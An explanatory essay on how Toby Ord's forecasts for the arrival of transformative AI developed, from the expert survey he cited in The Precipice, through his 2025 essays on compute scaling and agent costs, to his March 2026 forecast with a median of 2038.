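# Toby Ord on when transformative AI will arrive

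## The expert survey in "The Precipice" (2020)

Toby Ord is a philosopher and senior researcher at Oxford University. He is best known for *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, meaning events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to Forethought's profile page, *Toby Ord*, he has spent close to two decades considering the impacts of AI and has advised Google DeepMind and the United Nations. In 2020 he used other people's estimates of when very capable AI would arrive, and he published his own in 2026.

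An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a given level of ability or effect on the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI roughly as capable as humans across most mental tasks, though people draw the line in different places. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in March 2026, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't say at which step they entered the cloud, but it still made sense to plan for it while they were in the valley. For his own forecast he prefers transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if its goals were at odds with ours) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This definition depends largely on AI's effects on the world rather than its abilities alone, and transformative AI and AGI could arrive years apart. The 2020 book is about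 AGI and the 2026 forecast is about transformative AI, so their dates are not directly comparable.

Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years, and two figures roughly summarize the spread. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The 80% interval runs from the date by which they think it is 10% likely to the date by which they think it is 90% likely. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2090. Their median is 2040 and their 80% interval is sixty years wide, but they still see a 20% chance that AGI arrives outside it. The interval is also lopsided, with ten years before the median and fifty after, which the median alone doesn't show.

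### What Ord wrote about dates

In his chapter on AI, Ord cites a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine learning researchers rather than giving a date of his own. The survey asked when AI would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". On average, the researchers gave a 10% chance of this by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. A reader later posted this part of the chapter online as *The best way so far to explain AI risk*.

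Ord cautions that the survey result shows more about "what experts find plausible" than about when AGI will come, and that the experts disagreed a lot. He concludes only that the expert community, on average, thinks AGI is plausible within a decade and more likely than not within a century.

Elsewhere in the chapter, Ord writes that people who play down the risk and people who worry about it agree that AGI is "decades, not years" away. This is in tension with a 10% chance of AGI by 2025, five years after the book came out. He also warns that progress could come very suddenly, through an unpredictable breakthrough or through running the first intelligent systems on thousands of times as much hardware. He recalls a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico where everyone accepted the need for "conservative assumptions" about progress, but half of them meant allowing for slow research and the other half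 meant allowing for danger that arrives early.

### Inside the 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) conducted the survey and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. People with strong views about AI might have been more likely to answer, so the team kept the questionnaire to twelve minutes and didn't mention its subject in the invitation. They also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. This makes a large bias from those traits unlikely, but the two groups could still differ in opinions unrelated to them.

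Nobody in the survey simply named a year. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, and the team fitted a smooth curve through them. They then averaged the curves. If F_i(t) is respondent i's probability that such machines exist by year t, the group's probability is

F(t) = (1/n) × [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)]

and the headline median is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. So 2061 is not the average of the researchers' favourite years. Nor does "10% by 2025" mean that a typical researcher gave it 10%. The same figure would come out if everyone gave one chance in ten, or if a tenth of them were certain and the rest gave it no chance at all.

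Respondents' forecasts differed widely. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outdo humans at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. This gap is hard to explain by any technical evidence that one group had and the other lacked. Neither citation counts nor seniority predicted the answers.

The answers to a second question are a bigger problem. Grace and colleagues asked a subset of respondents when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This group gave a 50% chance within 122 years, or by about 2138, and a 10% chance within 20 years. The 50% date is 77 years later than the one for all tasks.

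The date for jobs should come no later than the date for tasks, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every job. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. The answers about particular jobs are odd in the same way. North American respondents expected the job of AI researcher to be automated in about 124 years, but expected all tasks, which presumably include AI research, to be automated in 74.

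The team found the same gap each time they repeated the survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) discuss possible causes in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a preprint on the later rounds. People may take "occupation" to include physical work, or may think about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to. They were asked to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the tasks question. Those who got the jobs question had to first consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers individually, which may have made automating all jobs seem harder. The team say they do not know what causes the gap.

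Smaller wording changes also affect the answers. Some respondents saw fixed probabilities and gave years, while others saw fixed years and gave probabilities. In the 2023 round, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of AI being able to do all tasks 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

The survey is a poor measure of when machines will overtake humans, because the estimated date moves by 77 years when "tasks" becomes "occupations" in the question. Katja Grace, who led the work, did not claim otherwise. In the 2018 podcast interview *How well can we actually predict the future?*, Wiblin and Harris report her view that such guesses are only weak evidence. But the survey does support the weaker claim that Ord drew from it. On either wording, researchers gave a real chance to machines overtaking humans within a couple of decades, and few people would answer that way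 if they thought it impossible.

### From one in two to one in ten

Ord needed the survey more for a probability than for a date. Later in *The Precipice*, he estimates about a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years, which is more than half of his one in six total for all existential risks combined. His rough explanation of the AI estimate starts from the expert community's overall view, which he describes as "something like a one in two chance" that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive in the coming century.

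Ord therefore takes the one in two figure from the experts, as he reads them, and uses it as a starting point. He does not present it as the result of his own study of AI progress. The rest of his estimate is his judgement about what happens once such AI arrives. If the total chance of catastrophe is one in ten and the chance of such AI is one in two, the implied chance of catastrophe given such AI is one in five.

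Ord's estimate of one in two by 2120, a century after the book's publication, falls between the survey's two sets of answers. The answers about tasks pass 50% in 2061, so they imply a chance well above one in two by 2120. The answers about occupations pass 50% around 2138, so they imply a chance slightly below one in two. Ord's estimate is closer to the occupation answers, and it depends much less on the wording of the question than the 2061 date does.

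The final estimate is also not very sensitive to timing. If AGI were certain to arrive this century and nothing else changed, the estimate would rise from one in ten to one in five. Ord says that each of his risk estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, so even this extreme change stays within his margin of error. However, he writes in the same chapter that the world may need more than a couple of decades to prepare. If so, an earlier date would raise both the chance that AGI arrives this century and the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does.

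### The repeats of 2022 and 2023

The team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports both rounds. It gives a figure of 2136 for the 2016 question about occupations, two years earlier than the original paper implies.

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks: 10% chance by | All tasks: 50% chance by | All occupations: 50% chance by |
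|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

For six years the median for all tasks hardly moved. A separate survey from 2019, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers, also put the 50% date at 2060. Then the median moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The 2023 team invited authors from six publication venues, up from two in earlier rounds, but respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the larger pool does not seem to explain the change.

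The 10% date, by contrast, went from 2025 to 2029 and then back to 2027, so it was later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey. The gap between tasks and occupations was still 69 years in the latest round. One response is to merge the two sets of answers, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* by AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, does in its suggested summary of "all tasks or occupations". Merging produces a single curve but does not show which group of respondents was nearer the truth.

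No later median from this series has appeared. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, Grace says the results of a fourth survey, from 2024, are "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats the 2023 round, to which 15% of some 20,000 researchers replied, as the most recent large expert survey. The closest thing to an update is a survey that asked a different panel a different question. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, supposing that it happens, a median date of 2050. That is three years later than the date from 2023, even though the institute's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, which should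 be easier than "every task". The requirement that a majority of experts agree may explain some of the difference.

Some evidence suggests that expert forecasts run late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, although they did better than superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. This makes it harder to treat 2047 as a neutral midpoint for the arrival of machines that can do everything, though errors over eighteen months do not prove that the date is too late.

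In the 2023 repeat of the survey, even the forecasts for the question about occupations reach 50% in 2116, within the century Ord was writing about. His estimate of one in two was a compromise between the two wordings, and it now looks more like the low end.

### "Too close"

The chapter gives the experts' dates for AGI but not Ord's own, so it is harder to say how near he thought AGI was in those years. His later recollections in the Forethought essay help a little. He writes that he was unsure whether to start *The Precipice* because he thought AGI "might just be too close", and he reckons a book needs about five years from the first plan to any real effect. After it came out, he believed for a time that there was not enough time for another. By March 2026, when he put his median for transformative AI at 2038, he had decided that he was mistaken about how strong this argument was.

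These are memories from six years after publication and include no probabilities, so they are weak evidence of a forecast. They can be consistent with "decades, not years", despite the apparent conflict. Someone who took seriously a 10% chance of AGI by 2025 could well hesitate over a project that takes five years to produce results, and still think that a wait of several decades was more likely.

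## The essays on scaling and inference (2025 onward)

In 2025 Ord published eight essays on how much computation it takes to improve AI. They are mostly about cost and mention dates only in passing. They bear on his timelines because much recent progress had come from companies paying for more computation, and a forecast depends partly on how long they can keep doing so.

### A million times the compute

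Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building a model. Forethought published Ord's first essay about it, *The Scaling Paradox*, in January 2025. He starts from a 2020 OpenAI paper that relates training compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. If L is the loss, C the training compute and k a constant, then

L = k × C^(−0.05)

If halving the loss requires multiplying compute by m, then m^(−0.05) = 1/2, so m = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about 1.05 million. In OpenAI's chart, loss likewise falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold.

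Ord calls this poor scaling because the compute required rises much faster than the quality. If accuracy is one divided by the loss, the compute a company needs grows as the 20th power of the accuracy it wants. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow that steeply. Ord cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, but this changes only the constant factor, so the next halving of the loss still takes a million times more compute than the last.

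In a May 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, Ord said the industry had already halved the loss once by spending a million times more. He said a second halving would take another millionfold increase, and after that it is "probably" game over.

Ord says useful abilities kept appearing partly because companies had a lot of room to increase their spending. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and large companies could still afford it. He also points out that loss is a technical measure, and that a model's value to its users could grow much faster than its loss falls. Because loss is a logarithm, halving it from 6 to 3 raises the probability the model typically gives to the correct next piece of text from about 0.25% to 5%, a twentyfold increase. The power law shows that each step is expensive, but it doesn't show how many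 more steps there are before AGI.

OpenAI has since made the optimistic version of this case, with graphs showing its compute and revenue both tripling every year. A reader raised these graphs with Ord in February 2026, in the online discussion *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). Ord accepted the numbers but doubted that the compute was causing the revenue, and thought it more likely that the revenue was paying for the compute. A short run of figures from one company can't show which explanation is right.

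Critics also questioned Ord's belief that companies had stopped getting much from larger training runs. His main example is GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute of GPT-4 and was soon retired by OpenAI. One commenter objected that it had scored ten times higher than GPT-4 on a test of real programming problems. Ord replied (*All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*) that the step still looked smaller to him than earlier ones, which had required entirely new tests to measure what the models could do, but he granted that the evidence was subjective.

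### Paying for every answer

Inference scaling means getting better answers by letting a trained model do more calculation on each task. OpenAI drew attention to it in September 2024 with o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company's charts showed o1's scores rising in a straight line as it did more calculation.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord explains why the line is less impressive than it looks. Because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that each further gain of, say, ten points takes several times as much compute as the last. Another research team had produced similar lines by brute force, running a model up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best answer. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than this, but OpenAI's charts gave little evidence either way.

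His main example is a preview version of o3, o1's successor. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, the best score rose from 32% with o1 to 88% with o3 in about three months. But the most expensive o3 run used over 1,000 times as much computation as the cheapest o1 run. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would do one for $3. OpenAI had also tuned that version of o3 for the test.

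Ord estimated that better algorithms and cheaper chips cut the cost of a given result about fourfold each year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap in cost would close in about five years (log(1,000)/log(4)). On this view, OpenAI was showing what would be affordable in 2030. Ord's best guess was that AI would beat that score for the same cost as a human in less than six years.

Ord (2025) reported in April that the estimated cost of the cheaper o3 run had risen from $20 to $200 per task, and presumed that the cost of the more expensive run had risen to $30,000. At the rate he uses for falling costs, a tenfold increase adds about 20 months to the time needed to reach a given cost.

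Others expected the price to fall sooner. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, advised readers in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* to plan for such abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) similarly objects to Ord's later work that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Ord had already assumed a fast decline, so the disagreement is about the rate. If costs fell tenfold a year instead of fourfold, the original gap would close in three years.

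In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord considers two ways companies might use the extra computation. One is to use it on customers' tasks. A model that needs 100 times as much computation per task can do only 1% as many tasks on the same chips, so such a model would spread through the economy more slowly. The first AI to match human workers might even cost more than those workers do.

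Companies might instead use inference compute during training. Ord's model for this is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It began with a network that judged moves without searching ahead. DeepMind had it search through thousands of possible continuations, which made it play much better but more slowly, and then trained the network to produce the same answers without the search. After 36 hours of repeating this cycle, it was stronger than the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. Ord thought companies might do something similar with language models, and that this would arguably count as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI. He stressed that it might not work, since Go has a clear winner and most of what people want from a language model has no equally clear measure of success.

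### Training on answers a machine can check

The reasoning models also needed a different kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, so nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem.

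The drawback is that the model learns little from each attempt. Ord quantified this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), which first appeared that September. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and is immediately shown the correct one. This provides at most 16 bits of information at first, and about 3 bits later, when the model can guess most tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on the longest tasks, before it is told whether it succeeded, which provides at most one bit. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information for the same amount of computation.

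Ord says these are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Some bits are also more useful than others, as knowing whether a proof works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's comment on a website. Ord guessed that models would still get very good at the subjects companies trained them on, but that the gains would spread less to everything else. If so, a higher test score would be weaker evidence of general ability than it used to be.

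In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate what the new training adds from what longer reasoning adds. He compared an Anthropic reasoning model with the model he assumed it was built from. On hard mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points, 6 from better answers of the same length and 28 from reasoning up to 30 times longer. Longer reasoning also accounted for 63% of the gain on a science test and 92% on a competition mathematics test. The comparison covers one pair of models from one company, but longer reasoning accounted for most of the gain on all three tests.

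Later that month, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (also a paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*), Ord asked how far companies could push the training itself. From OpenAI's charts, he estimated that raising a typical score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He combined this with earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference improves a model about as much as 100 times more ordinary training, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Achieving the same gain through reinforcement learning alone would take about a million times more of it.

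Companies could do this at first because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning is 1% of training compute, making it ten times larger adds only 9% to the total. But xAI suggested in July 2025 that it had used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on ordinary training for Grok 4. From there, ten times more reinforcement learning makes total training compute 5.5 times larger. Ord estimates that a millionfold increase would take five years of the world's electricity.

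Epoch AI said the data behind this was limited, which is fair. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its best-known chart, so Ord had to infer the scale, and other companies publish even less. The calculation of training costs is more reliable because it holds whatever the exact slope is, though it assumes that methods stay about as efficient as they were in 2025.

### The half-life of an AI agent

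METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. In early 2025 METR found that horizons on its mostly technical tasks were doubling every seven months. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks.

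Suppose an agent has the same chance p of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human task time. To finish a task of t minutes it has to survive every minute, so its chance of success is (1 − p)^t. Let h be the 50% time horizon, so that (1 − p)^h = 1/2. Then 1 − p = 2^(−1/h), and the chance of success on any task is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. The 99% horizon is about h/70.

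Ord tested the formula on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's figure was 15. It does worse on GPT-5, which came out later that year. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but METR measured about 25.

Gus Hamilton, who reanalysed METR's data, found that the error was systematic. He used a more flexible formula, which can be written as

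S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, and mostly around 0.6. In February 2026 Ord wrote that this had convinced him that agents probably do not have a constant half-life. With k = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for GPT-5 is about 21 minutes, much closer to METR's 25 than Ord's original prediction was. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it is 9 minutes, further from METR's 15 than his original prediction. The data for any single model are noisy, and METR's own figures come from fitting a curve.

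The correction matters most where people need reliable agents. Under Ord's first model, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does, or roughly four years later if horizons double every seven months. With k = 0.6, the lag is about ten doublings, or six years. But METR reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would cut the six years to three. These lags are uncertain, because two formulas, Hamilton's and METR's, fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

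### What an hour of agent work costs

METR tries to find the best performance each model can achieve, regardless of cost. Ord's last essay of 2025, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, examines those costs. He took a METR chart of performance against spending, divided the cost of each task by the hours a person would need for it, and compared the results with a human software engineer's rate of about $120 an hour.

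| Model | Cheapest rate per human-hour of work | Rate on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its gains level off |
| GPT-5 | about $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which suggested to Ord that part of METR's trend came from heavier spending. He noted that the chart covered few models and that its prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

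Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic problem. METR's curves show how well an agent does when it is cut off early, not how well it could do if it had planned for a small budget. An agent that leaves its answer until the end looks useless at low cost, even if it could have answered sooner. Ord called this a good point. In the essay he had described his evidence as moderate, but by February he was calling it weak evidence of a noisy trend, as Tremlett and Ord record. The chart does show that running agents near their limits was expensive in 2025, but not how fast the hourly cost was rising.

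### What Ord concluded about dates

None of the eight essays gives a year for AGI or transformative AI. What Ord wrote in them about timing points in different directions.

| Essay | What Ord wrote about timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| *The Scaling Paradox* | Scaling until 2030 may be enough for AI to start improving itself; a more efficient way of learning might someday bring a sudden jump | Earlier |
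| *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* | Matching o3's score at human cost will take years; treating the score as three months of progress leads people to overestimate future progress | Later than the headlines suggested |
| *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* | AlphaGo-style training could shorten timelines to transformative AGI, perhaps without outsiders knowing; high running costs could delay AGI's effects; progress is harder to predict | Both |
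| *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* | High reliability arrives years after 50% reliability | Later, for dependable agents |
| *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* | Nothing about dates | None |
| *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* | Nothing about dates | None |
| *How Well Does RL Scale?* | There may be one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap gains from reinforcement learning end | Later |
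| *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* | Practical uses will fall further and further behind METR's trend | Later, for practical use |

The clearest statement on timelines is in a summary at the top of a reposted version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*. According to the summary, compute will drive less progress than people might have thought, which "lengthens timelines" by an unspecified amount.

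Ord's 2025 interviews cover much of the same ground. His remark to 80,000 Hours about halving the loss implies a limit on spending but not a date. The podcast's description of that episode, *Graphs AI Companies Would Prefer You To Misunderstand*, says that progress is not slowing down, "far from it", but those words are not Ord's. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling, AI Agents, and Moratoria* (June 2025), he discussed the scaling paradox and the length of tasks agents can do.

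Some readers drew a stronger conclusion than Ord did. In *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader named Srdjan took the essays to mean that AI had hit a wall or was about to. Srdjan was unsure whether to believe this, because companies had already found new things to scale twice, and because better algorithms and chips would still multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years, even with no new method and no growth in AI's share of the economy. Ord replied that his own view was similar but milder. He thought the push from growing compute would soon weaken substantially without disappearing, that new methods might turn up, and that overall this "lengthens timelines somewhat". David Manheim, another commenter, answered that nobody knows how far AI is from AGI, and that if the distance is short, AGI could arrive before the slowdown matters.

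In the February 2026 discussion, Ord more specifically predicted that the contribution of growing compute to AI progress would fall by about half, though he called this only a rough description. He expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept growing, because METR doesn't penalise expensive runs. They did keep growing, and the doubling time in METR's November report is about half the one Ord was using in 2025. The slight slowdown he expected for 2026 has not appeared on that measure. However, his main prediction is about 2027 and later, and about progress at a price people can afford, which time horizons don't measure.

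In another comment, Ord recalls an exercise he ran in 2017 with colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which each person drew a probability curve for the arrival of AGI. His median was 2034, four years earlier than the 2038 he published in March 2026. But the 2038 date is for transformative AI, so the difference doesn't measure how much the scaling essays changed his forecast.

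## The published forecast of March 2026

In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, Ord gave his own probability curve for when transformative AI will arrive. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from about 2029 to about 2126, or 3 to 100 years away. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years.

The curve has a long late tail. The median wait of 12 years is four times the lower end of the interval, and the upper end is about eight times the median. Ord's figures are enough for a rough picture of where the probability lies:

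| Period | Probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to 2029 | 10% | 3.3 points |
| 2029 to 2031 | 10% | 5 points |
| 2031 to 2038 | 30% | 4.3 points |
| 2038 to 2126 | 40% | 0.5 points |
| After 2126, or never | 10% | – |

Ord's probability distribution peaks around 2030, but he sees only a 20% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by 2031. With a distribution like this, the world could change within a few years, but a wait of 10 to 20 years is more likely than a wait of just a few. Ord suspects that many people who argue about timelines are each repeating only one of these two points.

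Ord is wary of quoting the median alone. He writes that if a forecaster says "4 years", almost everyone will hear something like "between 3 and 5 years". In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he repeated the median of 2038 but said the best short answer was "We don't know".

### What has to happen by 2038

Ord chose to forecast transformative AI rather than AGI because he wanted a deadline for planning. People working on AI risk mostly need their work to have an effect before AI changes the world dramatically, since that change would probably disrupt any plan that takes longer. AGI is no longer a good marker of that point. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that existing models already qualified as AGI. Ord uses a stricter standard, and told 80,000 Hours that a system that can't run a café profitably probably shouldn't count, though he admitted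 that he couldn't prove this to someone who disagreed.

The essay first lists three milestones, any one of which would be enough: AI has the power to take over, it has doubled the rate of progress, or it has made half of all people permanently unemployable. For the forecast, Ord drops the unemployment milestone and requires both of the others, so the forecast date can't be earlier than the date for either one alone.

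One reader commented that these milestones are as vague as AGI. People could argue for years about whether AI was able to take over, as they have about whether AGI is here, so the milestones would become less useful as they got closer. Ord agreed that they are vague and might be reached at different times, but he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. If he forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, he would also need to forecast how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe. And he would have to work out whether 1% of those jobs would stay human for legal or personal reasons, which has nothing to do with the danger.

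This is a good reason to use the definition for planning, but the definition makes the forecast hard to score, because nobody can observe whether an AI would have succeeded in taking over if it had wanted to. Economists could at least try to measure a doubling of technological progress.

Ord cares about whether forecasts can be scored. In July he complained that many forecasters estimate when companies *could* build very advanced AI if nothing got in the way, rather than when it *will* exist, which he considers the more useful question. If governments agreed on a moratorium and 2040 passed without transformative AI, these forecasters would say that their prediction still stood, and nobody could show that they were wrong. Ord counts a moratorium as one of the ways AI can arrive late.

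Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, said he cared more about when transformative AI becomes technically feasible, because the world must decide by then whether to go ahead. Ord replied that it depends on what decision a person is making. He said that a researcher choosing between small improvements to current safety methods and a search for fundamentally better ones should care about any extra years, including years that a treaty provides.

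Unlike Ord, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, decided in its mid-2026 update to assume in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It thought this more informative than guessing how much of a slowdown there will be. Its dates are therefore not directly comparable with Ord's, but this difference probably explains little of the gap between them. Ord puts at least a 10% chance on people's choices keeping AGI from arriving by 2040. If the chance is 10% for transformative AI too, removing those cases from his curve moves the median only about a year earlier. If it is 20%, the median moves a little over two years earlier.

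### Why the range is so wide

Ord's case for a broad distribution starts from the fact that informed people have disagreed for years and still do. It doesn't depend on any technical claim about AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

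Ord reasons that when two experts disagree, each has the more accurate view about half the time. Anyone who gives a narrow range is therefore giving the others almost no chance of being right. The experts also know different things. Economists have studied earlier waves of automation and psychologists have studied human abilities, and no single forecaster can judge all of it. If you give equal weight to someone who is sure the date falls between 2027 and 2033 and someone who is sure it falls between 2040 and 2050, your own range runs from 2027 to 2050, even though neither of theirs is longer than ten years.

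The argument works only if the experts are forecasting the same event, and often they aren't. Amodei was talking about general intelligence and Erdil about remote jobs, so some of the apparent disagreement comes from their definitions. Ord is aware of this problem. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, includes "Forecasting very different things while using the same words" in a list of fourteen mistakes that Ord often sees. Taking other experts seriously also doesn't always lead to later dates. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who had criticised Ord's cost figures, wrote that deferring to others makes his distribution a bit wider and its median later, but also raises his probability of very early arrival.

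Ord also argues that many individual forecasters already have wide distributions. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027* and one of the best-known people to expect transformative AI soon. Kokotajlo's forecast is for when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In March his distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. The table compares his figures with Ord's and with the combined forecast from the 2023 expert survey by Katja Grace's team, all measured from the time of each forecast.

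| Forecast | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Late end ÷ early end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 1 year | 4 years | more than 25 years | over 25 |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | 9 months | 4 years | 14 years | about 19 |
| Ord, March 2026 | 3 years | 12 years | 100 years | about 33 |
| Grace survey, 2023 | 4 years | 24 years | more than 100 years | over 25 |

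Ord gave the July figures for Kokotajlo from memory, and the median may be out of date. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group had just brought its medians for this level of AI forward by about a year and a half. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. Kokotajlo's median for one moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

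Ord also points to forecasts from 2023 by Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, who all estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The three curves have the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and they overlap a lot. Since then Kokotajlo's has moved later and Erdil's earlier. Epoch AI also collected leading forecasts in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. The community forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, is also very broad, although over five years its average predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5.

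The Metaculus curve and the Grace surveys' averages combine many people's forecasts, so their width mostly reflects disagreement among forecasters and adds little separate evidence. A single person's curve, such as Kokotajlo's, is better evidence that individual forecasters are unsure.

Wiblin also worried about relying on those curves because the AI Futures team has spent much more time modelling fast progress than slow progress. The late part of its forecasts might be little more than an admission that things could take a lot longer. He also couldn't tell whether a distant date meant that the technology was very hard or that a war had destroyed civilisation. Ord doubted that the forecasters had war in mind, but he didn't really answer the point about how little time they had spent on slow progress.

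Some evidence supports Wiblin's suspicion. If Ord's July figures are right, Kokotajlo's 90% date moved more than ten years earlier in about four months, which would be odd for a number based on a detailed model. In the mid-2026 update, the model's chances of an automated coder were 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but one member of the team lowered them to 60% and 80% because those figures felt too confident. Such adjustments can be right, though. The group's old model gave a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, but Lifland had earlier put it at 2030, purely to allow for unknown problems, and now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

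Even if both of Ord's arguments succeed, they support a wide curve but give little reason to put its middle in any particular year. He doesn't derive 2038 from anything in the essay. It is about halfway between Kokotajlo's 2030 and Erdil's 2045, but he doesn't say he averaged them. When readers pressed him on the definition, he replied that the essay was about everyone's timelines and not mainly about his own prediction.

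### Whether the disagreement has lasted

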